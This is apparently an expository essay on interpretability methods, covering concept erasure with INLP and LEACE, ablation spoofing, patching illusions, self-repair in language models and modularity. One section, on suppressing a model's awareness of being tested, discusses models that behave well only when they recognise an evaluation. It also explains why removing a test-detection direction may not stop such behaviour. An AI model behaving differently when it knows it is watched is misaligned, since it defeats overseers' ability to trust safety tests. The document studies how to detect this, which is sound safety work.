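Probes could identify the ends of phrases quite well, but removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Linear probes fell to baseline after the removal, so the null result is fairly good evidence that BERT's final prediction step does not use this information. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used it in earlier layers.

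Erasing grammatical relations removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and random deletions on that scale were nearly as harmful. To check whether an erasure had removed only the intended property, the team gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained the prediction step. Word accuracy recovered fully for part of speech, reaching 97.3 per cent. For grammatical relations it recovered only to 73.8 per cent, so that erasure must have removed other useful information as well.

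The team also found that erasing a property in one layer did not keep it out of later ones. After they removed part-of-speech information from any of the first seven layers, probes on subsequent layers scored only about 6 to 13 percentage points lower than usual. The later layers presumably recovered it from the remaining information, such as the identity of the words. A linear probe's failure at the edited layer therefore doesn't show that the property is unavailable to the rest of the network.

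INLP deletes more than it needs to. In the two-coordinate example, the average activation is (0, 0) when y is 0 and (1, 1) when y is 1. Mean projection removes both copies of y in one step by projecting out the direction between these averages, (1, 1)/√2. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this method on gender information in word vectors. One projection prevented linear classifiers from recovering gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it disturbed the remaining information less.

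*LEACE* (2023) explains why the averages matter. It proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the feature. A linear predictor's average output for a class equals its output at the class's average activation. For any convex loss, such as cross-entropy, the average loss within a class is at least the loss at that average output. So if all the classes share one average, a linear predictor can do no better than a constant. The paper then derives the smallest edit that makes the averages equal:

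r(*x*) = *x* − W⁺PW(*x* − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P keeps only the part that is correlated with the feature, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from the original activation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that the formula removes at most one direction for a feature with two values.

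Erasing part of speech from one layer of BERT with this method, also called LEACE, removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information readable. INLP did the most damage in layer 6, while LEACE had only mild effects until layer 8 and did the most damage in layer 11. Much of the apparent importance of layer 6 was probably collateral damage from INLP. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) supports this reading. Random deletions hurt the model more than INLP did in two of its three cases, but they did not hurt it more than mean projection or LEACE in any of the three.

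The same doubt applies to Jiang's large losses. Parity has two values, so LEACE could hide it from linear probes by removing one direction, whereas Jiang removed up to 256 from the pretrained models. The random controls show that deleting so many dimensions is not harmful in itself, but INLP's later directions may still have contained useful information other than parity. Repeating the experiment with LEACE would help to separate the effect of losing parity from the effect of losing any other information.

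LEACE also makes it practical to erase a feature from every layer, so that later layers cannot recover it in linear form. *LEACE* calls this concept scrubbing. The procedure runs from the first layer to the last, fitting each erasure to activations that earlier erasures have changed. Scrubbing part of speech from LLaMA 30B raised its loss from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.62. Scrubbing with SAL, an older linear method, raised the loss to 3.16. SAL can achieve the same theoretical guarantee, so the extra damage suggests that it removed more unrelated information.

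Even perfect linear erasure leaves some information in place. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can still rank two groups better than chance when their averages are equal. For example, suppose two-thirds of one group score −1 and the rest score 2, while everyone in the other group scores 0. Both averages are 0, but a randomly chosen member of the second group has a two-thirds chance of outscoring one from the first. If the groups were the same size, a cut-off at −0.5 would also classify five out of six members correctly.

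Neural networks are nonlinear, so they may be able to use information that no linear probe can detect. According to Jiang, earlier researchers blocked one kind of nonlinear classifier, but other kinds could still recover the feature. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking every nonlinear classifier without ruining the activations is intractable unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. A null result after LEACE therefore concerns only the linear form of the feature, as does the null result at layer 10 of BERT.

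### Replacement values that mislead

Ablations can also add information. In the two-coordinate example, setting the first coordinate to zero gives it the value it has when y is 0. Later layers that read this coordinate will process every input as if y were 0, which may do more harm than having no information about y.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this effect spoofing, and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information that the network was using. A replacement value can make the network treat one input as another. It can also create a combination of activations that never occurred in training, with unpredictable results. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they replace the component with the constant that does the least damage:

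a\* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(x, a), M(x))]

M(x) is the normal output for input x, M(x, a) is the output with the component set to a constant a, and L measures how far apart they are. Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant. If g(a) is the average loss with the component set to a, such a replacement, when chosen at random, has a loss equal to an average of g, which can't be lower than g's minimum. A constant removes all information about the input, so any additional loss from zero, mean or resampling ablation must be due to spoofing.

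They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, a language model that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. For the median attention head or MLP layer, optimal ablation did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7 per cent as much as resampling and 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation. So most of the damage measured with the usual methods on this task seems to come from the replacement value.

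Spoofing casts more doubt on measured effects than on null results. If zero ablation leaves the model's outputs unchanged, optimal ablation must too, because its loss is never higher. But a large effect under zero ablation may mostly disappear with a better replacement. The best constant for one task can still preserve whatever the component contributes equally to all of that task's inputs, so a null result under optimal ablation shows only that the network's performance did not depend on how the component's output varied from one input to another.

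The theorem covers changes in the model's output but not changes in its internal activations, where the usual methods can disagree about the direction of an effect. In a small 2026 experiment on the language model Gemma-2-2B, a sparse autoencoder had a unit that responds when text repeats. Zeroing one attention head reduced the unit's activity by 57 per cent, which made the head look like its main source. Replacing the head's output with its average raised the activity by 7 per cent. The head probably never produced an output of exactly zero in training, so the first result may largely reflect an unfamiliar input to later layers. Both results could also be right, if the unit depends on the head's typical output but not on how that output varies. The experiment covered one layer of one model, so it shows that such disagreements can occur but not how common they are.

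### Patching through an inactive pathway

Activation patching at least uses values that the network produces, but this protection weakens when researchers patch only one direction. To patch from input A into input B along a direction *v* of length 1, they compute

*h*_B′ = *h*_B + (*p*_A − *p*_B)*v*

where *p*_A and *p*_B are the positions of the two activations along *v*. The result combines parts of two activations and may resemble neither.

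Suppose a layer's activation is (1, 0) for input A and (−1, 0) for input B. No later layer reads the first coordinate, but a later layer would change its output if the second coordinate were nonzero. Patching A's component along (1, 1)/√2 into B changes B's activation to (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The second coordinate is now nonzero, so the output can change as if the patch had replaced a feature that the network uses.

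Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. They found a case in GPT-2 small, on the same name-completion task, in an MLP layer that earlier research had judged almost irrelevant. Patching the whole layer increased the model's preference for the right name by about 0.4, measured as a difference in logits (the scores the model converts into probabilities). Patching a single direction, found by searching for a strong effect, reduced the preference by about 1.3. They even found a direction with a similar effect in a layer with random weights.

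A more benign explanation is that the layer contains two directions that carry the feature and normally cancel out, and patching one of them stops the cancellation. Makelov and colleagues agree that this is mathematically equivalent, but they find it implausible that networks contain so many pairs that cancel perfectly. They still accept patching along directions in some cases. In the residual stream of the same model, they found a direction for the position of the repeated name, and further experiments confirmed that the model uses it.

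In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Both teams could still accept that a large effect from patching a direction doesn't by itself establish that the network normally uses that direction. Patching the whole component is a useful check. If this has almost no effect but patching a direction inside the component has a strong one, the difference needs further explanation.

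### Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested

Verifying removal matters in practice for safety testing. A model might behave well in a test only because it recognises the test, and its behaviour there would then be a poor guide to its behaviour in real use. To check for this, a developer can look for an internal direction that distinguishes tests from real use, suppress it, and run the test again. If the model still behaves well, the developer may conclude that its good behaviour does not depend on recognising tests. This inference from a null ablation fails if the model can still recognise the test after the direction is suppressed.

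Steering can suppress a direction by subtracting the same vector from every activation, but it does not remove any linearly readable information. Suppose activations along the direction average 3 in tests and 1 in real use. Subtracting 2 changes the averages to 1 and −1, but the gap between them is still 2, so a new probe needs only a different threshold. The model's behaviour may still change, because its later layers are fixed and now receive during tests the value that used to indicate real use, which makes steering closer to patching than to erasure.

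Projecting out the direction removes the information the original probe used, but the model may hold a second copy of it. The developer should train a new probe on the edited activations, both at the edited layer and at later ones, and report its accuracy alongside the behavioural results. If the new probe can still detect tests, continued good behaviour is only weak evidence that the model did not depend on recognising them. Even if the model stops mentioning in its written reasoning that it is being tested, it may still hold that information.

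The labels are another source of error. A probe for tests may detect the length, format or topic of the prompts instead of whatever the model uses to recognise a test, just as the deception probes may have detected the system prompt. A new probe trained on the same prompts would have the same flaw, so its failure would give false reassurance that the erasure had worked. Checking the erasure on new kinds of test prompts would be more informative.

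If the model behaves worse after the edit, the developer has to suppress random directions by the same amount to rule out general damage. If only suppressing the chosen direction makes behaviour worse, the model's good behaviour probably depended on something along that direction, even if the removal was incomplete. Continued good behaviour requires more checking. Even after a verified linear erasure at every layer, it would show only that the model could behave well on those prompts without linearly readable information about being tested.

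## Whether the rest of the network compensates

An ablation can remove a feature completely and still leave the behaviour intact, because other components make up for the loss. A null result therefore rules out the feature's involvement only if no other component compensates. Compensation can occur through redundancy, when a second component was already doing the same job, or through self-repair, when a later component changes its activity in response to the ablation.

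### How compensation hides a component

Suppose components A and B each have an activation of 1, and the strength of the behaviour is max(A, B).

| Ablated | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | max(1, 1) = 1 |
| A | max(0, 1) = 1 |
| B | max(1, 0) = 1 |
| A and B | max(0, 0) = 0 |

Ablating either component alone doesn't change the behaviour, although only these two components produce it. A researcher who ablated them one at a time would wrongly rule out both.

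For self-repair, suppose an attention head adds 2.0 to the logit of the right word. When a researcher ablates it, later heads add 1.4 more than before, so the logit falls by only 0.6. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the difference as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Δlogit is the change in the logit. ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit without passing through any later component. Here the self-repair is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4.

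The same 1.4 can arise because an inactive backup starts to supply the answer, or because a component that normally counteracts the head's output stops doing so once that output is gone.

| | Head | Later component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, before ablation | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Backup, after | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Opposition, before ablation | 2.0 | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| Opposition, after | 0 | 0 | 0 |

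The total falls by 0.6 in both cases. With opposition, 0.6 was the head's net contribution, because the later component cancelled the rest. With a backup, the head was supplying the full 2.0, but the total falls by only 0.6 because the backup replaces the other 1.4 after the ablation.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first known case of self-repair came from GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for every attention head that the model uses to pick the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John at the store. They found a circuit of 26 heads. Three of these, the Name Mover Heads, attend to the right name and copy it to the output.

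To check for other copies, the team ablated all three together, replacing their outputs with averages from sentences that mention three unrelated names. The model's preference for the right name, normally 3.56 logits, fell by only 5 per cent. The team then found eight Backup Name Mover Heads that contributed to the answer in the ablated model. Four had already behaved much like Name Movers before the ablation, while others had attended to both names equally or favoured the wrong one.

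Two other heads also contributed to the self-repair. They normally lower the score of the right name, but after the ablation they did so less, and one even began to raise it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair to these two heads, a figure calculated by dividing the change in their contributions by the total change across all later components.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, then found self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and recorded how much every layer contributed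 directly to the most likely next word.

When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, layer 20 contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally push down the leading word, also pushed it down less. In the middle layers, where these two responses were strongest, together they restored about 70 per cent of the lost logits. That is enough to make a component look minor, but the remaining 30 per cent should still be detectable in a reasonably large sample.

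### Self-repair on ordinary text

Both of those studies used narrow tasks. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual attention heads in several model families on The Pile, a large and varied text collection. For each head, they looked at the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the ablation improved the prediction.

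Some self-repair comes from a scaling step rather than from another head or neuron. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, S. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, instead of −0.5. The 2 per cent difference in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as rough.

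A few neurons in the last MLP layer did much of the remaining repair, mostly by reducing their opposition to the head's effect. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in that layer, and in over 40 per cent of cases the strongest single neuron offset at least a tenth of the ablated head's direct effect. But these neurons changed from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 per cent of tokens. A researcher therefore can't expect to find one fixed backup and ablate it along with the head.

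Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one, and that ablation releases an opposition that was already present. They studied how four open models judged statements true or false. The models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, have seven to nine billion parameters, date from 2024 and are small by current standards. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the effect on the verdict.

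Instead of deleting the core neurons, the team moved them in steps from their normal value towards their value on the partner statement. The setting λ is 1 at the normal value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the partner's value. At each step, the team measured how much various later units contributed to the verdict, and fitted a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes independently of the core, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. If own is 0 and γ is −1.4, the unit contributes −1.4 in the normal run and 0 when the core holds no information about the answer, which are the numbers for opposition in the table above. The contribution of a backup that activates only when the signal disappears would instead stay flat until that point and then rise.

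Of 81 later units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the contributions at two intermediate settings fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91. The result supports opposition over switching on, at least for these units. But the team tested only one task and had selected units whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. On GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads the method could reach fitted the rule, and all seven were opponents. The other three may work by a different mechanism.

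The choice of replacement value can exaggerate compensation. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Replacing the activation with the midpoint, 2, puts the neuron at λ = 0 on the same scale. Zero ablation puts it at λ = −2, which is further from its normal value than the false statement puts it. If the linear relationship still held there, the unit with γ = −1.4 would contribute +2.8 and appear to compensate strongly.

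### Causal independence of mechanisms

Reasoning from interventions assumes that a causal system consists of separate mechanisms, and that intervening on one leaves the others unchanged. Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward have made this assumption explicit. In a causal model, every variable has its own equation, and an intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and keeps the rest. Philosophers call this property modularity, but the term doesn't mean that a network has specialised modules.

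Taken strictly, self-repair does not violate the requirement. Ablating layer 18 doesn't change the weights of layer 20, which applies the same function to a different input. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a component *x* that normally equals the input *u*, and an output

y = x + f(x, u), where f(x, u) = 0 if x = u, and u otherwise

In the normal run, *y* = *u* + 0 = *u*. If *u* is, say, 5 and an ablation sets *x* to 0, then *y* = 0 + 5 = 5, the same as before. The function *f* has not changed, but its output has gone from 0 to 5.

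Self-repair does violate a stronger form of independence, in which the other components keep contributing what they contributed before. Researchers need this stronger form to measure a component's contribution by the drop in performance when it is ablated. Whether an ablation leaves a backup head "as it was" also depends on how researchers describe the head. Ablating the Name Movers makes it false that the head is inactive on the name task, but it remains true that the head copies the name unless an earlier head has already done so. However, researchers can only write the second description once they know how the head responds to ablations elsewhere.

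Biologists face a similar problem with gene knockouts, in which they disable a gene and look for changes in the organism. Many knockouts have no visible effect, even when the gene is normally active in development. The philosopher Sandra Mitchell has used such cases to argue against the assumption that mechanisms are independent, because the rest of a gene network may reorganise and preserve the outcome. A knockout with no visible effect therefore doesn't show that the gene had no function.

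Compensation should be easier to study in neural networks than in mice. A mouse embryo developing without a gene can change which other genes its cells use, whereas an ablated network runs with its existing weights, which fix every response in advance. Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict the strength of a unit's response by comparing what the core neuron writes with what the unit reads. The rank correlation was between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models.

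### Causes that single ablations miss

Ablation relies on a counterfactual idea of causation, in which C caused E if E would not have happened without C. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) takes two familiar objections to this idea and applies them to neural networks. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit it together, the bottle would have broken without either one, so neither counts as a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination, as in max(A, B). If Suzy's rock arrives first but Billy's would otherwise have broken the bottle, this is preemption. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption.

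According to Mueller, simple ablations find the component that acts first, and researchers discover its backup only after ablating it. This is true when the backup compensates for only part of the lost effect. If the backup compensates fully, ablating the first component leaves the output unchanged, so simple ablation misses both. Wang and colleagues found the Name Mover heads by measuring their direct effects, and might well have overlooked them with ordinary ablation.

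Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of several components usually add up, so each has some measurable effect. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could lose any single MLP layer after the first and still do the name task well, but could not do it with all of those layers removed. This is weak evidence of redundancy, because removing nearly every MLP would probably ruin most of the model's abilities.

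Mueller proposes activating components as well as ablating them. If A and B both start at 0, switching on either one raises max(A, B) from 0 to 1, which shows that both contribute. Activation alone would miss other arrangements, such as min(A, B), the smaller of the two, where switching on one component has no effect while the other is off. Ablating either one removes that behaviour, so researchers who use both interventions can detect both arrangements.

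A component can also affect other components without affecting the output. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a component may trigger a response that cancels its own effect. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that a fast approximation to activation patching can miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel.

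Measuring effects inside the network can recover some of these components. Mueller re-examined a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, in which a unit for number sequences appeared to have no inputs. By measuring effects on that unit's activation instead of on the model's output, Mueller found earlier units that respond to particular numbers and to lists of numbers. The original search had left these out because it included only units that affected the output.

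### Ablating components together

Defenders of ruling out propose ablating suspected backups along with the component, which settles the matter in the max(A, B) example.

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B two sequences of arbitrary tokens that followed a pattern, such as ABA, and asked it to complete a third. They identified one kind of head that represents each token by its role in the pattern, a second that predicts the next role, and a third that retrieves the matching token. They scored every head by activation patching, then ablated heads cumulatively, starting with the highest scores.

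The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero for all three kinds. As a control, the team ablated the lowest-scoring head in the same layer in place of each high-scoring one, and the probability reached zero only after almost every head was gone. The difference shows that the remaining heads could not compensate for the loss of the high-scoring ones, and that the first result was not just general damage from losing many heads. The test used only 20 prompts, but the contrast is large.

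This is strong evidence about the high-scoring heads, but it comes from an ablation that had an effect. The control is closer to what an argument for ruling out needs, because the model kept some of its ability with a great many low-scoring heads ablated. So those heads do not jointly do a job that is essential to the task and that no other head can do. Some of them could still be backups for the high-scoring heads, which remained in place during most of the control. GPT-2's backup heads would also have looked unimportant while the Name Movers were working.

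A joint null ablation therefore has the same weakness as a single one. If the behaviour is max(A, B, D), ablating A and B together still has no effect. Wang and colleagues ablated every Name Mover they knew of, and the model still performed almost normally. If they had treated this near-null result as evidence that the heads didn't matter, they would have ruled out the three heads that mainly produce the answer.

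### Freezing later components

Researchers can also prevent self-repair by holding later components at the values they had in the normal run. In the earlier example, ablating the head while freezing the later heads lowers the logit by the full 2.0. Wang and colleagues developed a version called path patching, which changes what one component sends to chosen recipients and freezes the other attention heads. Rushing and Nanda recommend it, along with freezing the scaling step.

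Freezing does nothing about redundancy. With B frozen at its normal value of 1, ablating A still gives max(0, 1) = 1.

Freezing later heads can also create false nulls. In GPT-2's name circuit, four heads called S-Inhibition Heads reduce the Name Movers' attention to the repeated name. If a researcher freezes all later heads, this effect cannot reach the output, and the S-Inhibition Heads appear to do little. The researcher has to let the Name Movers respond while freezing the backup heads, which requires knowing much of the circuit beforehand.

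Researchers can measure a component's direct effect without ablation, by calculating how far its output points towards the right word. The rest of the network cannot compensate, because nothing has been removed. In Chinchilla, direct effects agreed poorly with ablation results except in the late layers. The early layers had almost no direct effect, even though ablating them did great damage. So a small direct effect is poor evidence that a component is irrelevant, though a large one shows that it contributed to the answer in the normal run.

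### The number of combinations

The only general way to guard against redundancy is to ablate every combination of components, and *n* components have 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. A researcher could test all 10,296 pairs of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, but not the sets of six, which number about 11 billion. In a large model, even ablating one component at a time can take too many runs. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model for a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and patching each one takes a separate run.

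Researchers therefore search selectively. To test whether their circuit was complete, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then compared how well each did the task. A large difference would mean that the circuit was missing parts the whole model could use. When they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, the differences were small, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But when they used a greedy search, which adds whichever head increases the difference most, they found sets with differences of up to 3.09 logits, or 87 per cent of the model's normal preference for the right name.

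Mueller also suggests greedy search as a compromise, but it needs a first ablation that changes the output. Under max(A, B), ablating either component alone changes nothing, so the search can't distinguish A or B from an irrelevant component. Starting with every candidate ablated and restoring them one at a time avoids this problem, provided the rest of the network still works well enough for the behaviour to return.

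Another option is to ablate large random sets. A random half of the candidates includes both members of a redundant pair about a quarter of the time, and all six members of a redundant group about once in 64 trials, so this needs far fewer runs than testing every set of six. But it works only if the network can lose half of the candidates without general damage, as Llama 3 70B may be able to do with its low-scoring heads. If the behaviour fails whichever half is missing, the test cannot show whether the ablation removed a backup or damaged the network in general.

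## Where modularity breaks the match between component and feature

Even when an ablation removes its target and nothing compensates, the result can mislead if no single component is responsible for the feature. A network that divides the work between modules may handle the feature well and still have no component that satisfies the matching constraint, because no single ablation has effects that fit the feature's whole profile.

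The constraint also fails in a network with no modularity. If every neuron contributed a little to every ability, ablating any group of neurons would make the network slightly worse at everything. No group would fit the profile of grammatical number, so the constraint would rule out all of them.

A network is structurally modular if its units form groups with strong connections within groups and weak ones between them. It is functionally modular if different parts do separable jobs. Ablation removes a piece of structure, but researchers use it to draw conclusions about function, so the inference requires the structural groups to match the parts that do separable jobs.

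### Inferring function from damage

Neuropsychologists have argued over this inference for decades, because brain injury is their equivalent of ablation. They infer how a healthy mind is organised from what patients can no longer do. McGeer (2007), in *Why neuroscience matters to cognitive neuropsychology*, explains that the inference assumes the mind consists of modules organised in much the same way in everyone. It also assumes that damage can impair one module and spare the others, and that the undamaged parts do not reorganise into something new.

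The most valued evidence in neuropsychology is the double dissociation, in which two patients have opposite impairments. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, gives an example from reading. Patient KT could read all regular words and invented words, but only 47 per cent of irregular words. Patient WB could read 90 per cent of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. KT's results alone might mean only that irregular words are harder, but WB's make that explanation unlikely. A natural conclusion is that one module stores known words and another applies spelling rules. Each patient also provides something close to a null result, because the damage spared one of the abilities.

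Alfonso Caramazza and Max Coltheart, two prominent defenders of the method, use it to rule hypotheses out. In a passage McGeer quotes, they say that a single patient can refute a hypothesis about the mind by showing a pattern of performance that would be impossible if the hypothesis were true. Coltheart goes further and argues that facts about the brain cannot confirm or refute a model of cognition, just as knowing a computer's hardware reveals nothing serious about its software. On this view, a module of the mind need not occupy its own region of the brain. Critics object that the method is circular, because researchers need a theory of the modules before they can say which abilities a patient has lost. Caramazza replies that theory shapes the data in every science, and that the method should be judged by the progress it makes.

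McGeer answers that many different architectures could produce the same behaviour. A researcher can usually save a mistaken account of the architecture by changing the account of what the injury damaged. Evidence from the brain can limit such adjustments, so McGeer wants behavioural and brain evidence to constrain each other. Interpretability researchers have the advantage of knowing exactly which component they removed, but that doesn't tell them whether it did one whole job.

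In *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, Farah (1994) attacked the assumption that undamaged parts keep working as before, and named it the locality assumption. Farah reanalysed three selective impairments, which affect knowledge of living things, the ability to disengage visual attention, and the conscious recognition of faces. Farah argued that in all three cases, dropping locality and treating processing as graded, distributed and interactive gave a more plausible account of the healthy mind. One reply, *local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), agreed that locality was doubtful but argued that this did not require accepting distributed representations. Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, asked in what sense Farah's own models violated it.

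Locality is closely related to the causal independence that self-repair violates. It requires that the parts of a system that survive damage keep working exactly as before. A network could satisfy locality perfectly and still spread one function over several parts.

### A double dissociation without modules

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, showed how badly the standard inference can go wrong in a network whose workings are known. The paper started from another pair of patients. CAV could read 55 per cent of abstract words but only 36 per cent of concrete ones, while PW could read 67 per cent of concrete words but only 13 per cent of abstract ones. The standard inference is that the brain has separate modules for the two kinds of word.

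The network learned to read 40 words aloud by way of their meanings. Units for letters fed a hidden layer, which fed 98 units for features of meaning, and these led to units for sounds. "Clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and corrected small errors there. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they benefited more from this correction, while abstract words depended more on the direct connections from the letters.

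Cutting connections between the letters and the hidden layer mainly impaired abstract words, while cutting connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words. Both sets of connections process both kinds of word, to different degrees, but someone who saw only the test scores would infer a module for each kind.

Bullinaria regards the dispute as largely about the word "module", since the lesions correctly showed that the two sites contribute differently. That seems right. The mistake would be to label one site "abstract words" and conclude that it plays no part in reading concrete ones.

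Other demonstrations use networks with no such difference between sites. Bullinaria trained one on regular and irregular items, and balanced the two by making the irregular ones about 30 times as frequent. The network then lost mostly regular items after light damage and mostly irregular ones after heavy damage. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* attributes apparent double dissociations in a single-mechanism network to the tails of a bell curve, because enough random damage will occasionally produce each pattern. This last problem is less serious for ablation because an interpretability researcher, unlike a neuropsychologist, can repeat the same damage as often as necessary and compare its effects with those of ablating hundreds of random components.

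### A network with two modules

In an invented example, a network chooses the right verb 95 per cent of the time. Module A handles agreement in short sentences and module B handles it in long ones. Each scores 50 per cent, which is chance, on the other's sentences. Each ablation removes its target completely and leaves the other module unchanged.

| Ablated | Short sentences (%) | Long sentences (%) | Even mix (%) |
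|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| A | 50 | 95 | 72.5 |
| B | 95 | 50 | 72.5 |
| A and B | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Grammatical number matters equally in short and long sentences, so ablating a component that carries it should affect agreement in both. Ablating module A affects only short sentences, and ablating module B affects only long ones. A researcher who applies the matching constraint strictly must therefore rule out both modules. Ablating anything else has no effect on agreement, so the researcher has ruled out every component, even though the network plainly uses number.

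The effect of ablating A is even harder to detect when the test contains few short sentences. If only 5 per cent of the sentences are short, ablating A lowers accuracy from 95 to 92.75 per cent. In a test of 200 sentences, that is a difference of four or five answers, which is easy to mistake for noise. If none of the sentences are short, ablating A doesn't change accuracy at all.

Probes do somewhat better in this case. If A holds number only for short sentences, a probe on A will also score about 72.5 per cent on the even mix, because it can decode number in half of the sentences and guesses on the rest. Few researchers would conclude from that score that A contains no information about number. The ablation is just as informative if researchers treat the fall from 95 to 72.5 per cent as an effect. They go wrong when they rule a component out because it matches the feature only partially.

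### Division of labour by context

Trained networks can divide up a task in this way. The clearest case in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) is a network that receives four numbers and has to output *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, both modulo 100. One adder would be enough if the network sent each pair through it in turn.

To find which weights each sum needs, the team froze the trained network and learned a mask that marks each weight as kept or removed. The training rewards the mask for correct answers and penalises it for every weight it keeps, which leaves a small subnetwork that can still do the task. Inverting the mask removes that subnetwork and keeps everything else. The table gives the results for an LSTM.

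| Weights kept | Accuracy on *a* + *b* (%) | Accuracy on *c* + *d* (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Those for *a* + *b* | 100 | 1 |
| All except those for *a* + *b* | 2 | 100 |
| Those for *c* + *d* | 1 | 100 |
| All except those for *c* + *d* | 99 | 2 |

With 100 possible answers, chance accuracy is 1 per cent. The low scores are partly inevitable, because the two sums enter and leave the network through different units, and removing a sum's input connections would ruin it however the network did the addition. The high scores are more informative, because if the sums had shared an adder, removing the weights for one would have damaged the other. In effect the network learned addition twice, so neither subnetwork behaves as a component for addition in general would. A simpler feed-forward network separated the sums less cleanly, scoring 94 and 92 per cent on the surviving sum and about 20 per cent on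 the removed one.

Across their experiments, Csordás and colleagues found that whether tasks shared weights depended mainly on whether they had the same inputs and outputs, and much less on whether they needed the same computation. They suspect that it is hard for a network to route different data to a shared module without also changing the data. If so, the boundaries between modules may follow details of format or position that a researcher looking for "addition" or "grammatical number" would never test.

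### One module computes, another applies

Suppose one module works out whether the subject is singular or plural, and another uses the answer to choose the verb. Removing the second module ruins number agreement, but it also ruins the choice between *am* and *is*, which depends on person rather than number. Removing the first ruins number agreement and the choice between *it* and *they*. If the researcher's profile of expected effects covers only number agreement in verbs, both modules fail the test because removing either one has effects outside that profile. If the profile also included pronouns, the module that computes number would pass, because the hypothesis would then predict its effect on *it* and *they*.

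*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel et al., 2026) reports an arrangement of this kind in language models that grade text. Developers often use one model to score another's output, and the scores can depend on how they ask. Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

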